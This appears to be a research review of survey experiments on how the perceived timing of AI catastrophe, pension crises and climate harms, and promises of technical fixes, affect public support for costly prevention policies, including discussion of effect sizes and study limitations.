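This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so respondents can't simply agree with everything. But its scores show only how strong each message is compared with the others. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages made people more willing to act or none did. The test had no control group and did not measure policy views before and after people saw the messages.

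Trippenbach and colleagues blame the low score partly on how distant and abstract extinction feels. But their messages on jobs and extinction differed in much more than timing. People may have disliked the extinction messages because they were frightening, unfamiliar or hard to believe. Testing whether timing matters would require messages about the same disaster in 2030 and in 2060. Three of the four researchers work for organisations that do public campaigns or policy work, and the team recommends a strategy built on jobs and children. The result was unwelcome, though, for campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction.

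Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings that AI could cause human extinction distract people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Concern about problems such as job loss and discrimination remained high even after dramatic warnings.

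In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People can easily exaggerate such self-reported changes when the purpose of a study is obvious.

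People may not need to fear a catastrophe to support policies against one. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found support for six policies whether or not participants worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If most people already support such measures, telling them that advanced AI is near can't increase support much. It might still change how much they would pay, but none of these message tests included a price.

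### Experiments since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Menon and Zhang's experiment with newer dates. A new version would be worthwhile, because 2026 is no longer a forecast and an expert prediction of 2030 may seem more credible than it did in March 2024. A researcher might compare 2028, 2032 and 2060, ask participants when they expect advanced AI both before and after they read the text, and include safety policies with stated costs.

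*The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a different way to make risks feel close. Instead of a date, people receive a scenario in which AI shows how a policy failure might affect them personally. The results are consistent with closeness changing policy views, but the researchers measured both at the same time, so they could not show that one caused the other. Personal detail also had a drawback in one experiment, where 13% of responses to failure scenarios focused on the person's own predicament rather than on science funding policy.

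Several registered experiments vary what people learn about AI, though none is known to vary only the date when advanced AI is expected. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to give people in low- and middle-income countries one of six short lessons, one of which covers job losses. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing workers or making them more productive. Their outcome measures include whether people sign up to improve their skills, which is closer to real behaviour than a stated opinion.

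Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* compares expert predictions with a simulated encounter in which AI acts as a coworker or competitor. The experiment, with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany, could show whether people ignore forecasts but respond to something that resembles experience. The registered trial with the most relevant title is *Anticipating AI*, which concerns beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. It was due to finish in September 2026. Its public entry omits the design so that participants cannot find out what it tests.

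## Experiments that vary when a policy pays off

Researchers have found it much easier to change people's beliefs about when a policy will pay off than their beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive. In experiments on pensions, disaster prevention and other long-term policies, people prefer earlier benefits, but usually only moderately. This preference seems to come partly from doubt that governments will deliver the benefits. People show no special dislike of benefits that arrive after their own deaths.

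### A pension crisis in 5, 10 or 40 years

*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) describes an experiment on Social Security with 1,067 US adults. A survey company had recruited them to its panel by dialling random telephone numbers, so the sample was better than most in this field.

Participants read a short account of Social Security's finances over several screens. It said that the program would run into trouble in 2013, 2018 or 2048 (5, 10 or 40 years away). One possible reform would immediately raise the average worker's payroll tax by $300 a year and cut the typical pensioner's benefits by the same amount. The savings would build up until the stated date and prevent larger tax rises and benefit cuts then. Some participants read that the avoided losses would be "much larger" than the costs, and others read that the avoided losses would be $600 a year.

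The account also warned that the plan would make it harder for people to make ends meet now. Everyone then said whether they supported the plan, whether they were willing to pay its costs, and whether it was a good idea for the government to adopt it. Between 40% and 44% answered each question favourably. Jacobs and Matthews combined the answers into a scale from 0 (strongest opposition) to 1 (strongest support).

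The dates clearly changed what people believed. When asked afterwards how soon Social Security would run into trouble, the three groups gave median answers of 6, 10 and 20 years. Menon and Zhang's texts about AI did not have nearly as large an effect, perhaps because few people have firm views on pension finances and because the pension text stated the date as a fact instead of attributing it to forecasters. Even so, many people did not accept the 40-year date. The 5-year and 40-year groups read dates 35 years apart, but their answers differed by only about 15 years on average.

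Average support was 0.45 when the crisis was 5 years away, 0.40 at 10 years and 0.35 at 40 years. The difference of 0.10 between 5 and 40 years is statistically significant, but the difference between 10 and 40 years is not. Each question had four possible answers, so moving one step, for example from "somewhat oppose" to "somewhat support", changes a person's score on that question by a third. Average support would therefore differ by 0.10 if three people in ten moved one step in the same direction on every question.

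This effect is moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation. It is twice the smallest difference that Menon and Zhang's experiment could reliably detect, and about as large as the difference in support associated with having a college degree. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.17) because it comes from only the 374 people who read about a benefit of fixed size.

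### A longer wait also meant a higher total cost

The reform's yearly cost lasted until the crisis, so the average worker would pay $1,500 in total if the crisis was 5 years away and $12,000 if it was 40 years away. As a result, the plan's real rate of return fell from about 15% a year to about 2%. People may have disliked the 40-year plan because it was a worse deal, rather than because its benefits were distant.

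To test this, Jacobs and Matthews gave other participants versions in which the avoided loss grew with the delay. It was $350 a year after 5 years, $400 after 10 and $950 after 40, roughly equivalent to $300 growing at 2.9% a year. Increasing the avoided loss did not significantly reduce the effect of delay. They conclude that people noticed the delay but not the rate of return.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test was weak. Those amounts treat the cost as a single payment, but people would pay every year. In the published article, Jacobs and Matthews calculate that the avoided loss would have to be roughly 17 times larger after 40 years than after 5 to give the same return. The working paper includes a version that accounts for yearly payments, but it compared only the 10-year and 40-year dates, among 180 people. The estimates were also imprecise. For the version with the simpler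 amounts, the standard error was nearly 0.06, compared with a timing effect of 0.10, so a worse return could explain a good part of that effect.

### Impatience or doubt

People might prefer earlier benefits because they are impatient, give less attention to distant events, or doubt that distant benefits will arrive. Inattention is an unlikely explanation here because a summary of the plan's costs and benefits stayed on the screen while people answered, whichever date they had read.

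To separate impatience from doubt, Jacobs and Matthews told some participants that experts considered the reform easy to carry out and that similar reforms had worked smoothly. If doubt causes discounting, this reassurance should make people care less about the delay. But it raised their confidence by only 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, and in the working paper it did not significantly change how much they cared about the delay.

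Jacobs and Matthews then compared people who trusted the government with people who did not. A 40-year promise has to survive many elections, and each new government could spend the savings on something else. People who expect politicians to waste money should therefore worry more about a 40-year promise than a 5-year one, while people who trust the government have less reason to distinguish between the two. Impatience should affect both groups.

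The results fit this reasoning. Among people who thought the government wasted "a lot" of tax money, willingness to pay was 0.15 higher when the crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. Among everyone else, the difference was about zero. When Jacobs and Matthews looked only at people who had received no reassurance, the effect rose to 0.18 in the first group and was still not detectable in the second.

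This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Answers to two other questions about trust, on whether officials were crooked and whether government served everyone or a few big interests, made no difference. The pattern was clear only for willingness to pay, and it was significant there only at the 10% level. Only 19 participants chose the most trusting answer, so almost everyone in the "trusting" group thought the government wasted "some" tax money.

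The failure to detect an effect of delay among trusting people also does not show that there is none. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.14, which includes the average effect of 0.10. Trusting people may therefore discount the future as much as anyone else.

### What the published article adds

The 2012 article included a second round of interviews from the summer of 2008. Average support was 0.40, the same as in the working paper, but the effect of timing may have been slightly smaller. Jacobs and Matthews wrote in 2013 that support was "nearly 20 percent higher" for the 5-year crisis than for the 40-year one, whereas in the working paper it was 29% higher (0.449 ÷ 0.349). If "nearly 20 percent" is also a relative difference, the effect fell from 0.10 to roughly 0.07.

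The published results gave stronger evidence for doubt as the explanation. The reassurance now significantly reduced the effect of timing, and delay still mattered only to people with little trust in government. Trust had no significant effect on how long people spent reading or on when they expected the crisis, so Jacobs and Matthews argue that trusting people had not simply read the text less carefully. Delay also mattered more when the benefit was described only as "much larger" than when it was given as $600, probably because a vague promise leaves more room for doubt.

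The article found little evidence that impatience explained the results. It also found little evidence for consumption smoothing, which here means preferring to pay later because one expects to be richer by then. In the Ramsey rule, growth raises the discount rate because of this preference. If people rarely think this way about pensions, expecting AI to make everyone richer may also do little to reduce their willingness to pay for later benefits.

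Impatience may still matter for some policies. In *Valuing the Future*, Bechtel and colleagues found that patient people were more supportive of local investments with delayed benefits, but not of more complex long-term policies. People may more easily apply their usual attitude to waiting when they can picture what they will get.

If people discount later benefits mainly because they doubt politicians, shorter AI timelines should matter most to those who distrust the government. Later politicians have fewer chances to cancel a safety programme that must work within 5 years than one that must last for 40. But this reasoning applies better to a fund that builds up over decades than to a rule that companies must follow at once, since a rule leaves no savings for a later government to spend.

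### Who runs the policy and who can spend the money

In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, Jacobs and Matthews (2017) later tested whether people would pay more when they had better reason to believe a promise. They ran three survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, varying which institution was in charge of a public investment and what rules governed the money.

In one experiment, people were much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government would oversee the work than when Congress would. Jacobs and Matthews report in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods with their taxes* that people also trusted the military much more than Congress, with an especially large gap among conservatives. In a related LSE article, they say that conservatives care about roads and schools no less than liberals do, but have less faith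 that officials will keep their promises.

Jacobs and Matthews found that people were also more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the revenue would go into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. A trust fund does not make the benefits arrive sooner, so impatience cannot explain this preference.

These experiments provide better evidence about trust than the pension experiment did, because the researchers assigned the institution at random. This avoids the problem that people who distrust the government may also differ from others in many other ways. The experiments show that credible promises raise willingness to pay, but they do not show how much of the preference for earlier benefits comes from doubt that later ones will arrive. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the delay and the institution together and check whether people mind the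 delay less when they trust the institution.

An AI safety tax might therefore be more popular if the money went to a protected fund for safety research instead of the general budget. Who ran the fund might also matter. People who trust the military to repair roads may not trust it to test AI systems, and local governments could hardly do that work.

### Finland and Japan

Other researchers have used conjoint experiments to compare the importance of delay and other policy features. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) builds on two of these experiments, one by Christensen and Rapeli in Finland and one by Sparkman, Lee and Macdonald in Japan.

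In February 2019, Christensen and Rapeli gave about 830 Finnish adults seven choices between pairs of policies. The policies varied in seven ways, including their subject, cost, chance of success and size of benefits. The benefits would arrive within 0–2, 5–10 or 20–30 years.

Finns were about as likely to choose a policy that paid off in 5–10 years as one that paid off almost immediately, but a delay of 20–30 years made them 3.7 percentage points less likely to choose it. Cost mattered far more. They were about 19 points less likely to choose a policy with a large tax increase than one with no tax increase.

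There was weak evidence that people are less willing to pay for distant benefits. A small tax increase had almost no effect when the benefits would come within ten years, but made people about 7 points less likely to choose a policy whose benefits were 20–30 years away. This result could easily be due to chance. The design allowed 28 comparisons of this kind, and only two were statistically significant. One or two would be expected to be significant even if delay changed none of the effects being compared.

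Trust made no significant difference to the effect of delay in Finland. This conflicts with Jacobs and Matthews less than Christensen and Rapeli suggest. The Finnish study measured trust in parliament, politicians and parties, and Jacobs and Matthews also found that general trust in government made no difference. In their study, only beliefs about wasted money mattered. The Finnish study also had only 87 people in its high-trust group, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

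The Finnish experiment also told people how likely each policy was to work. In the pension experiment, people who received no reassurance had to judge this for themselves and may have assumed that a more distant benefit was less certain. If doubt causes most discounting, stating the chance of success should reduce the effects of both delay and trust. The small effect of delay in Finland is therefore consistent with Jacobs and Matthews's explanation.

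The Japanese experiment found a steadier preference for early benefits. Sparkman and colleagues asked people to choose between life-saving policies that differed in how soon the benefits would come and how far away the beneficiaries lived. According to Barnfield, support fell roughly in a straight line as the delay increased, up to 50 years. This suggests that people mind an extra ten years about as much at the end of a long wait as at the beginning. With a constant discount rate, each extra decade would reduce the value by less than the one before.

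### Whether the end of one's own life matters

If people prefer early benefits because they want to be alive to enjoy them, their support should drop sharply when the benefits would come after their deaths. Barnfield tested this in April 2023 with 2,405 British adults from Prolific, an opt-in panel. The sample had about 800 people in each of three age groups, so that both young and old respondents could consider benefits within and beyond their likely lifetimes.

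Each person made eight choices between two policies that would save British lives. The policies varied in policy area, cost (£10 million to £500 million), number of lives saved (500 to 100,000) and delay before the benefits. Half of the sample saw the delay as a number of years. The other half read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

People who read about their own lifetime were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off shortly after their death than one that paid off while they were alive, and 14 points less likely to choose one that paid off long after their death. The longer wait therefore lowered support by another 6 points, even though respondents would not be alive in either case.

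The results for people who saw a number of years are more informative, because Barnfield could compare delays that extended beyond a typical lifetime with delays that did not. The last column of this table shows each drop per extra decade, because the steps differed in length.

| Age group | Increase in delay | Crosses the end of a typical life | Drop in the chance of choosing the policy | Drop per decade |
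|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | Yes | 4 points | 2.7 points |
| 20–34 | 65 to 100 years | No | 12 points | 3.4 points |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | Yes | 7 points | 3.5 points |
| 35–54 | 65 to 100 years | No | 10 points | 2.9 points |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | Yes | 10 points | 5.0 points |
| 55 and over | 30 to 50 years | No | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| 55 and over | 65 to 100 years | No | 8 points | 2.3 points |

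The drop per decade is slightly larger at the end of a typical life in the two older groups and slightly smaller in the youngest. No group shows the sudden fall that the lifetime idea predicts. The age groups are broad, which could hide a fall at a different point for each person, so Barnfield later asked the participants how long they expected to live. Using the 1,995 replies did not change the pattern.

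Barnfield found that people aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy with a 50-year delay than one with a 10-year delay, when the policies' other features varied at random. For example, if they chose policies with a 10-year delay in 65% of the pairs that included one, they would choose policies with a 50-year delay in 46% of the pairs that included one. A person who cares only a little about delay may still let it decide between two policies that are otherwise about equally good, so the result does not mean that 19% of people reject long delays.

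The effect of delay also depends on what else varies between the policies. If all the policies had cost the same and saved the same number of lives, far more of the choices would have depended on delay. This may partly explain why delay mattered less in Finland, where each policy had seven features, than in Britain, where each had four.

### Lives saved and the length of the wait

In Barnfield's experiment, the number of lives saved mattered more than the delay. People strongly preferred saving 100,000 lives far in the future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. This shows that they do not ignore the distant future, but the test is easy because one policy saves 200 times as many lives. Someone who discounts lives at 3% a year should still prefer saving 100,000 lives in 100 years to saving 500 in 10 years. They would need a discount rate above about 6% (ln 200 ÷ 90) to prefer the earlier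 policy.

Barnfield also checked whether some kinds of people mind delay less than others. People discounted the future about as much whether or not they believed strongly in helping everyone equally, however distant, and whether or not they often thought about the future. Discounting was also similar between left and right, and between parents and non-parents. Gazmararian, however, found that becoming a parent made people more supportive of climate action. Parents may care more about the future in general without minding a delay of a given length any less.

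Barnfield concludes that selfishness is not the main reason people prefer early benefits, and suggests that doubt about long-term promises is a better explanation. The experiment did not measure doubt, so it does not establish the second claim. People might also prefer early benefits because they feel closer to their grandchildren's generation than to later ones, or because they think saving lives sooner is better.

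These results weaken the idea that a shorter AI timeline raises willingness to pay by bringing the danger within people's own lifetimes. But the policies saved the lives of unnamed British people rather than directly protecting the respondent. Barnfield acknowledges that whether benefits arrive within people's lifetimes could matter more for policies that affect them personally. A law that might stop AI from killing the respondent would affect them personally, unlike flood defences elsewhere in the country.

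### Comparison with a 3% discount rate

At a discount rate of 3% a year, compounded continuously, a benefit 5 years away is worth e^(−0.03 × 5), or 86%, of what it would be worth if received today, and a benefit 40 years away is worth e^(−0.03 × 40), or 30%. Delaying the benefit from 5 years to 40 should therefore reduce its value by about 65%. In the pension experiment, average support fell by only 22%, from 0.45 to 0.35.

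Support for a policy does not rise and fall in proportion to the value of its benefits, so we cannot conclude that Americans discount the future at less than 3%. Suppose a plan costs $100 now and prevents a loss of $1,000. At a 3% discount rate, preventing the loss is worth $861 if it is 5 years away and $301 if it is 40 years away. A person who discounts at that rate should support the plan in both cases. If the plan prevents a loss of only $250, she should support it at 5 years, when the benefit is worth $215, and oppose it at 40 years, when it is worth $75.

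The actual pension reform was more like the second plan. It offered a return of about 15% a year if the crisis was 5 years away and 2% if it was 40 years away. Anyone who discounted at 3% and considered only the money should have supported the reform with the crisis 5 years away and opposed it with the crisis 40 years away. If everyone had done so, support would have fallen from 1 to 0. It fell by only 0.10, so most people must have based their answers largely on something else, such as their opinion of taxes or their sympathy for pensioners.

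A conjoint experiment could provide a better estimate of the discount rate, because it can show how much larger a benefit must be to make up for a delay. Suppose a 20-year delay makes people 10 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, and each doubling of the number of lives saved makes them 5 percentage points more likely to choose it. The policy would have to save four times as many lives to make up for the delay, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year (ln 4 ÷ 20). Researchers could then compare the discount rates of people who expect advanced AI soon with those of people who don't.

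People seem more impatient when they make choices about their own money than when they judge public policies. Senecal, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Normative arguments from experts and peers reduce delay discounting*, note that the vast majority of studies find discount rates well above market interest rates. Someone who would rather have $50 today than $60 next year may still support a policy whose benefits arrive in 20 years, perhaps because she sees it as a benefit to society rather than a payment to herself. Her choices about money are therefore a poor guide to how a shorter AI timeline would change her views on safety policy.

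### What changes when the costs are hypothetical

Nobody in these experiments had to pay for the policies they chose. Some of the experiments also made the cost easy to ignore. The most expensive policy in Barnfield's experiment cost £500 million, or about £7 for each person in Britain, and respondents were not told that they would have to pay it themselves. The results show which policies people prefer, but they are weak evidence of what people would give up to get them.

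Even if people overstate what they would pay because the costs are hypothetical, the measured effect of timing may still be accurate. If they exaggerate by the same amount whether a benefit is 5 or 40 years away, the difference between the two answers stays the same. But if they want to appear concerned about future generations, they may exaggerate more for distant benefits, and the experiment would then underestimate how much a delay reduces support.

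The pension experiment weakly suggests that delay matters more when people think about the cost. Among people who distrusted the government's use of money, the gap in support between the 5-year and 40-year versions was 0.13 on the combined scale and 0.15 on the question about willingness to pay. This difference is small and could be due to chance. Jacobs and Matthews suggest that people examine the timing of benefits more closely when they focus on what they would have to give up. If they are right, people would care more about the delay when facing a real tax than they did in these surveys.

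## Climate experiments on nearer threats and promised technical fixes

Climate researchers have run far more experiments than AI researchers on whether people do more about a threat that seems nearer, and whether they do less when they expect technology to solve the problem. Changing only when the harm is said to arrive has rarely changed support for policy. Messages that make the harm vivid raise belief and concern a little, but they have not made people work harder to prevent it. There is less evidence on technical fixes, and it conflicts, possibly because some fixes reassure people and others frighten them.

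### When the harm arrives

Dutt and Gonzalez (2010), in *Why Do We Want to Delay Actions on Climate Change?*, varied when the harm would occur. They gave 101 students four choices between paying a $1,400 carbon tax now and waiting. Waiting carried a 5% or 95% chance of a tax of either $18,000 in 10 years or $340,000 in 100 years. Half of the students read these figures. The others had to discover them by clicking unlabelled buttons, with each year of delay lasting one second.

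| Chance of the later tax | Later tax | Waited, after reading the figures | Waited, after clicking | Waiting is cheaper at discount rates above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $18,000 in 10 years | 16% | 30% | 28% |
| 95% | $340,000 in 100 years | 12% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | $18,000 in 10 years | 55% | 74% | 0% |
| 5% | $340,000 in 100 years | 44% | 74% | 2.5% |

The chance of the tax had a large effect, but its date made no significant difference. The tax also grew with the delay, so this result does not show that people ignore dates. To someone who discounts at about 3.3% a year, $18,000 in 10 years and $340,000 in 100 years are worth the same today. The sample was also so small that a difference of 10 points or more could have gone undetected.

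The second row is odd because only about one in ten students chose to wait, though hardly any could expect to be alive in 100 years. Dutt and Gonzalez had told them to imagine earning $55,000 a year, so a bill of $340,000 may have seemed ruinous whenever it was due. The students also didn't face an actual delayed bill, since they lost at most 55 cents per choice from a $7 payment.

### Deadlines for acting

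Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro, in *Discounting or Ideology?*, varied the deadline for action. In November 2013, they recruited 801 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Everyone read that the world was close to a tipping point beyond which climate change might be irreversible. The text then called for either a tax on emissions or emissions cuts that would limit extreme weather. It said this had to happen "immediately", "within 1 year" or "within 10 years", or gave no deadline.

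On average, the deadline had no detectable effect on people's willingness to cut their own emissions, their support for legislation or their views on the federal climate budget. About 200 people saw each deadline, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.28 standard deviations. The group without a deadline had also read about the tipping point, which may already have made the problem seem urgent.

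The same experiment is a rare test of whether people who are impatient about money react more to a change of deadline. Bolsen and colleagues asked participants to choose between $250 now and $410 in a year, and about half took the $250, which implies an annual discount rate above 64%. Those who chose the $250 and those who chose the $410 reacted to the deadlines in much the same way. Bolsen and colleagues also report that impatient people were less supportive of climate action, but they seem to have labelled the people who chose the $410 as impatient, which makes this result hard to interpret.

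*Emphasizing Urgency of Climate Change Is Insufficient to Increase Policy Support* (Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, 2021) found that messages presenting climate change in a different time frame increased neither support for policy nor feelings of dread. The study included 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States, so a small sample is a less likely explanation for the null result.

*How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* tests nearness in time separately from other kinds of nearness. In a conjoint experiment, 700 Republicans considered natural disasters that varied independently in when and where they would strike, how likely and severe they were, and whom they would harm. How soon a disaster would strike generally had no significant effect on support for climate action, but disasters that would harm participants' own social group raised support by 2 to 5 percentage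 points.

One well-known deadline did seem to have an effect. After a 2018 report by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, many news outlets said the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Patrice Kohl and colleagues tested an article with this message on more than 1,000 people. According to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, the article made climate change seem more threatening and raised support for making it a government priority.

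People who read about the deadline became more confident that they and others could do something useful, although critics had feared it would cause despair. An article denying that there was a deadline also raised confidence, so the deadline may not have been the reason. Because the comparison group read neither article, the experiment cannot separate the effect of "12 years" from the effect of reading about a catastrophe. Participants could also call something a priority without having to pay for it.

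### The same date in different words

People can feel that an event is closer without learning anything new about its date. Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, compared stating the calendar year of a threat with stating the number of years left. They worked with a news service that told 23,035 users that drought would displace 700 million people either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of the users who received the "in 7 years" version, 2.5% clicked, compared with 1.9% for "by 2030".

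In another of their experiments, 295 people chose whether $100 should go to a charity protecting Andean bears or one protecting sea turtles. When the text gave the number of years until the bears would become extinct, 54% chose the bear charity, compared with 41% when it gave the calendar year. The choice cost participants nothing, because the researchers paid the $100, and only for one participant drawn at random.

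The study has since appeared in the Journal of Consumer Research. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) describes the study's result as more "support for action", but neither outcome was support for a policy. The finding may still be useful to AI researchers. Menon and Zhang's texts used calendar years, and "within two years" might have felt nearer to their readers than "2026" did.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

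In the largest experiment on climate messages, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to a control group or to one of 11 messages or tasks, one of which was designed to make climate change feel closer. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and could do tedious work to help plant trees.

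| Outcome | Most effective message or task | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter to a future adult | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information online | Frightening facts | +12.1% |
| Pages of work completed to plant trees (0–8) | None | No increase, and several caused a decrease |

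The message that raised belief most changed much more than how near in time climate change seemed. Participants read that climate change was already affecting every region, and then about two recent disasters near them. For Americans, these were a record heatwave in 2021 and the hurricanes of 2017. Participants also wrote about how climate change would affect their family and community, imagining that it was happening today. The 2.3-point increase could have come from the nearby locations, the focus on family and community, or the evidence that disasters were already happening. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if people learned only that a harm would come in 2030 instead of 2060.

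The letter, which raised policy support the most, asked people to imagine a child now under 5 who would be 30 in about 2055, and to tell that person what they had done and wanted to do to protect the planet. Like Gazmararian's writing task for parents, it gave people someone to care about in the future without making the harm seem any closer. It raised support among almost everyone except the firmest sceptics, while the message about nearness did little to raise policy support among people who doubted climate change.

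To plant a tree, participants had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could complete up to eight pages and stop at any time. No message increased the number of pages they completed, and four appeared to reduce it, including the letter and the message about nearness.

Tiredness may explain the reductions, because the tasks that lowered tree planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five messages appeared to increase planting, but the letter and the message about nearness were not among them. Time spent is partly a result of the message, so the adjusted comparison is less reliable than the original randomized one. Half of the participants also completed all eight pages, so they could not have done more. The experiment is good evidence that feeling closer to a threat does not make people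 work much harder straight afterwards, but poor evidence that it discourages them.

### The dispute over psychological distance

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), a research review, found little support for the assumption behind many climate campaigns that people do too little because climate change feels far away. The review covered 27 opinion polls from around the world, in which most people said that climate change was already happening and close to them. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had begun, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023).

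The review also covered 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change seemed. The Conversation's *Most people already think climate change is here and now* reports very little evidence that these attempts increased climate action. Some surveys found that people who thought climate change mainly affected faraway places were more motivated to support action, perhaps because they worried about poorer countries.

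*Climate Change From a Distance* combines two surveys and an experiment. As expected, people who felt closer to climate change consistently did more about it and supported climate policy more, but deliberately changing how close it felt did not reliably change behaviour. People who already care about climate change probably notice more of its effects around them, which would produce the correlation even if feeling close had no effect.

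Defenders of the idea cite the 63-country experiment. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, published in December 2025, points out that the message that most strengthened belief reduced psychological distance, and argues that the letter did too, by making future generations feel socially closer. This is a reasonable defence of the broader theory, but it does not support the claim that an earlier date makes people more willing to pay, because neither task changed only the date.

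### Why concern changes more easily than support for costly policies

A message about climate damage gives people direct evidence that the problem is real and serious, but little information about whether a carbon tax would work or what it would cost them. People who read about floods in their own county may become more worried and still think that a petrol tax would only make their drive to work more expensive.

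Stantcheva, a Harvard economist, and her colleagues surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. Videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for them, but videos that showed only the effects of climate change did not. Support depended on whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether their own household would lose.

A policy's price also affects how many people a message can persuade. Suppose a woman would pay $100 a year to prevent climate damage, and a message that the threat is near raises this to $130. She will then accept a policy that costs her $120 but reject one that costs $500. If few people were already willing to pay close to $500, a message that raises everyone's limit by 30% will barely change support for the $500 policy.

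Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's results fit this explanation. People who saw climate change as urgent were more supportive of policies that would place a light burden on them personally, but not of policies that would place a heavy one. Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us* gives long-term temperature and emissions targets as examples of the light burdens, and eating less meat and using petrol cars less as examples of the heavy ones. Telling people about the purpose and importance of the more burdensome measures did increase support for them.

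The average policy score in the 63-country experiment hides this difference because its nine items included both taxes on fossil fuels, flights and meat and measures such as protecting forests, keeping waterways clean and building more charging stations. The letter's 2.6-point effect could have come mainly from the cheaper measures. Polls on AI safety have the same weakness when they combine support for testing rules, which most people would hardly notice, with support for a halt that might delay new medicines.

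### Carbon removal and solar geoengineering

People who expect a future invention to deal with climate change may see less reason to cut emissions now. Researchers call this moral hazard, a term from insurance for the tendency to take less care when something else limits the damage. They have mostly studied it with carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere.

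Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found signs of moral hazard when they told American adults about carbon removal. Reading about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon from the air, made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened were less supportive of cutting emissions. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect.

The reduction in support was an indirect effect, estimated by combining the fall in perceived threat with the link between threat and policy views. In some cases, reading about carbon removal also increased support in other ways, so the total reduction was smaller than the indirect effect alone. Feeling less threatened may be reasonable, since a technology that removes carbon dioxide would reduce the harm from past emissions.

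Merk and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in an experiment with real money. They told some of their roughly 650 participants about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let everyone pay to offset carbon emissions. People who had learned about the technology paid for more offsets. They apparently saw the spraying as a threat in itself, and perhaps as a sign that the climate problem had become desperate.

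The two experiments differ in technology, country and outcome, so their results do not contradict each other. Prevention can seem less necessary when a promised fix sounds safe, and more attractive when the fix sounds dangerous. Only Merk and colleagues measured what people actually gave up, but buying an offset is a private decision, and people might react differently to a tax that everyone must pay.

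*Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* describes another experiment, a 2013 survey of 610 British adults. Some read the moral hazard argument, that geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and others read a counter-argument. Overall, respondents found the warning more convincing. Climate change sceptics were more likely to say that geoengineering would reduce their own motivation to change their behaviour. But many sceptics were probably doing little already, and people are often poor at predicting how they would react.

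Expecting rapid technological change is more like having general faith in progress than believing in any single invention. Meijers and Rutjens (2014) reported that reading texts affirming scientific progress made people less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways, apparently because it made the world seem more orderly. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with support for a costly policy as the outcome.

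None of these experiments tests the economic argument for waiting, which depends on how quickly prevention will become cheaper. Researchers could test it by telling one group that a safeguard costing $200 a year today will cost $50 in four years, telling another that its price will not fall, and asking both whether the government should buy it now.

### How far the climate results apply to AI

People are already familiar with climate change, which limits what any message about it can achieve. In the 63-country experiment, average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, and several messages worked best on people who were unsure. Far fewer people have settled views about AI catastrophe, so evidence that it is close could change beliefs more than climate messages do. That would not necessarily make people willing to pay, because $500 a year is no easier to accept for an unfamiliar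 risk.

Climate change is also much more partisan than AI in the United States. In the study by Bolsen and colleagues, deadlines and impatience together explained less than 1% of the variation in views on the federal climate budget, and adding political ideology raised this to 33%. Conservatives were more supportive of a bigger budget when the deadline was further away, perhaps because they associated the word "immediately" with liberals. A nearer date may be less likely to provoke this reaction for AI, since Democrats and Republicans disagree less about it, but that could change if one party adopts short timelines as its message.

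The start date matters less when harm is gradual. If serious climate damage starts in 2040 instead of 2050, a 50-year-old will live through ten more years of heatwaves and floods, but she will probably live through some either way. If AI killed everyone in 2040 instead of 2050, she would lose ten years of her life. Null results from climate experiments are therefore weaker evidence about sudden catastrophes than about slow changes such as job losses.

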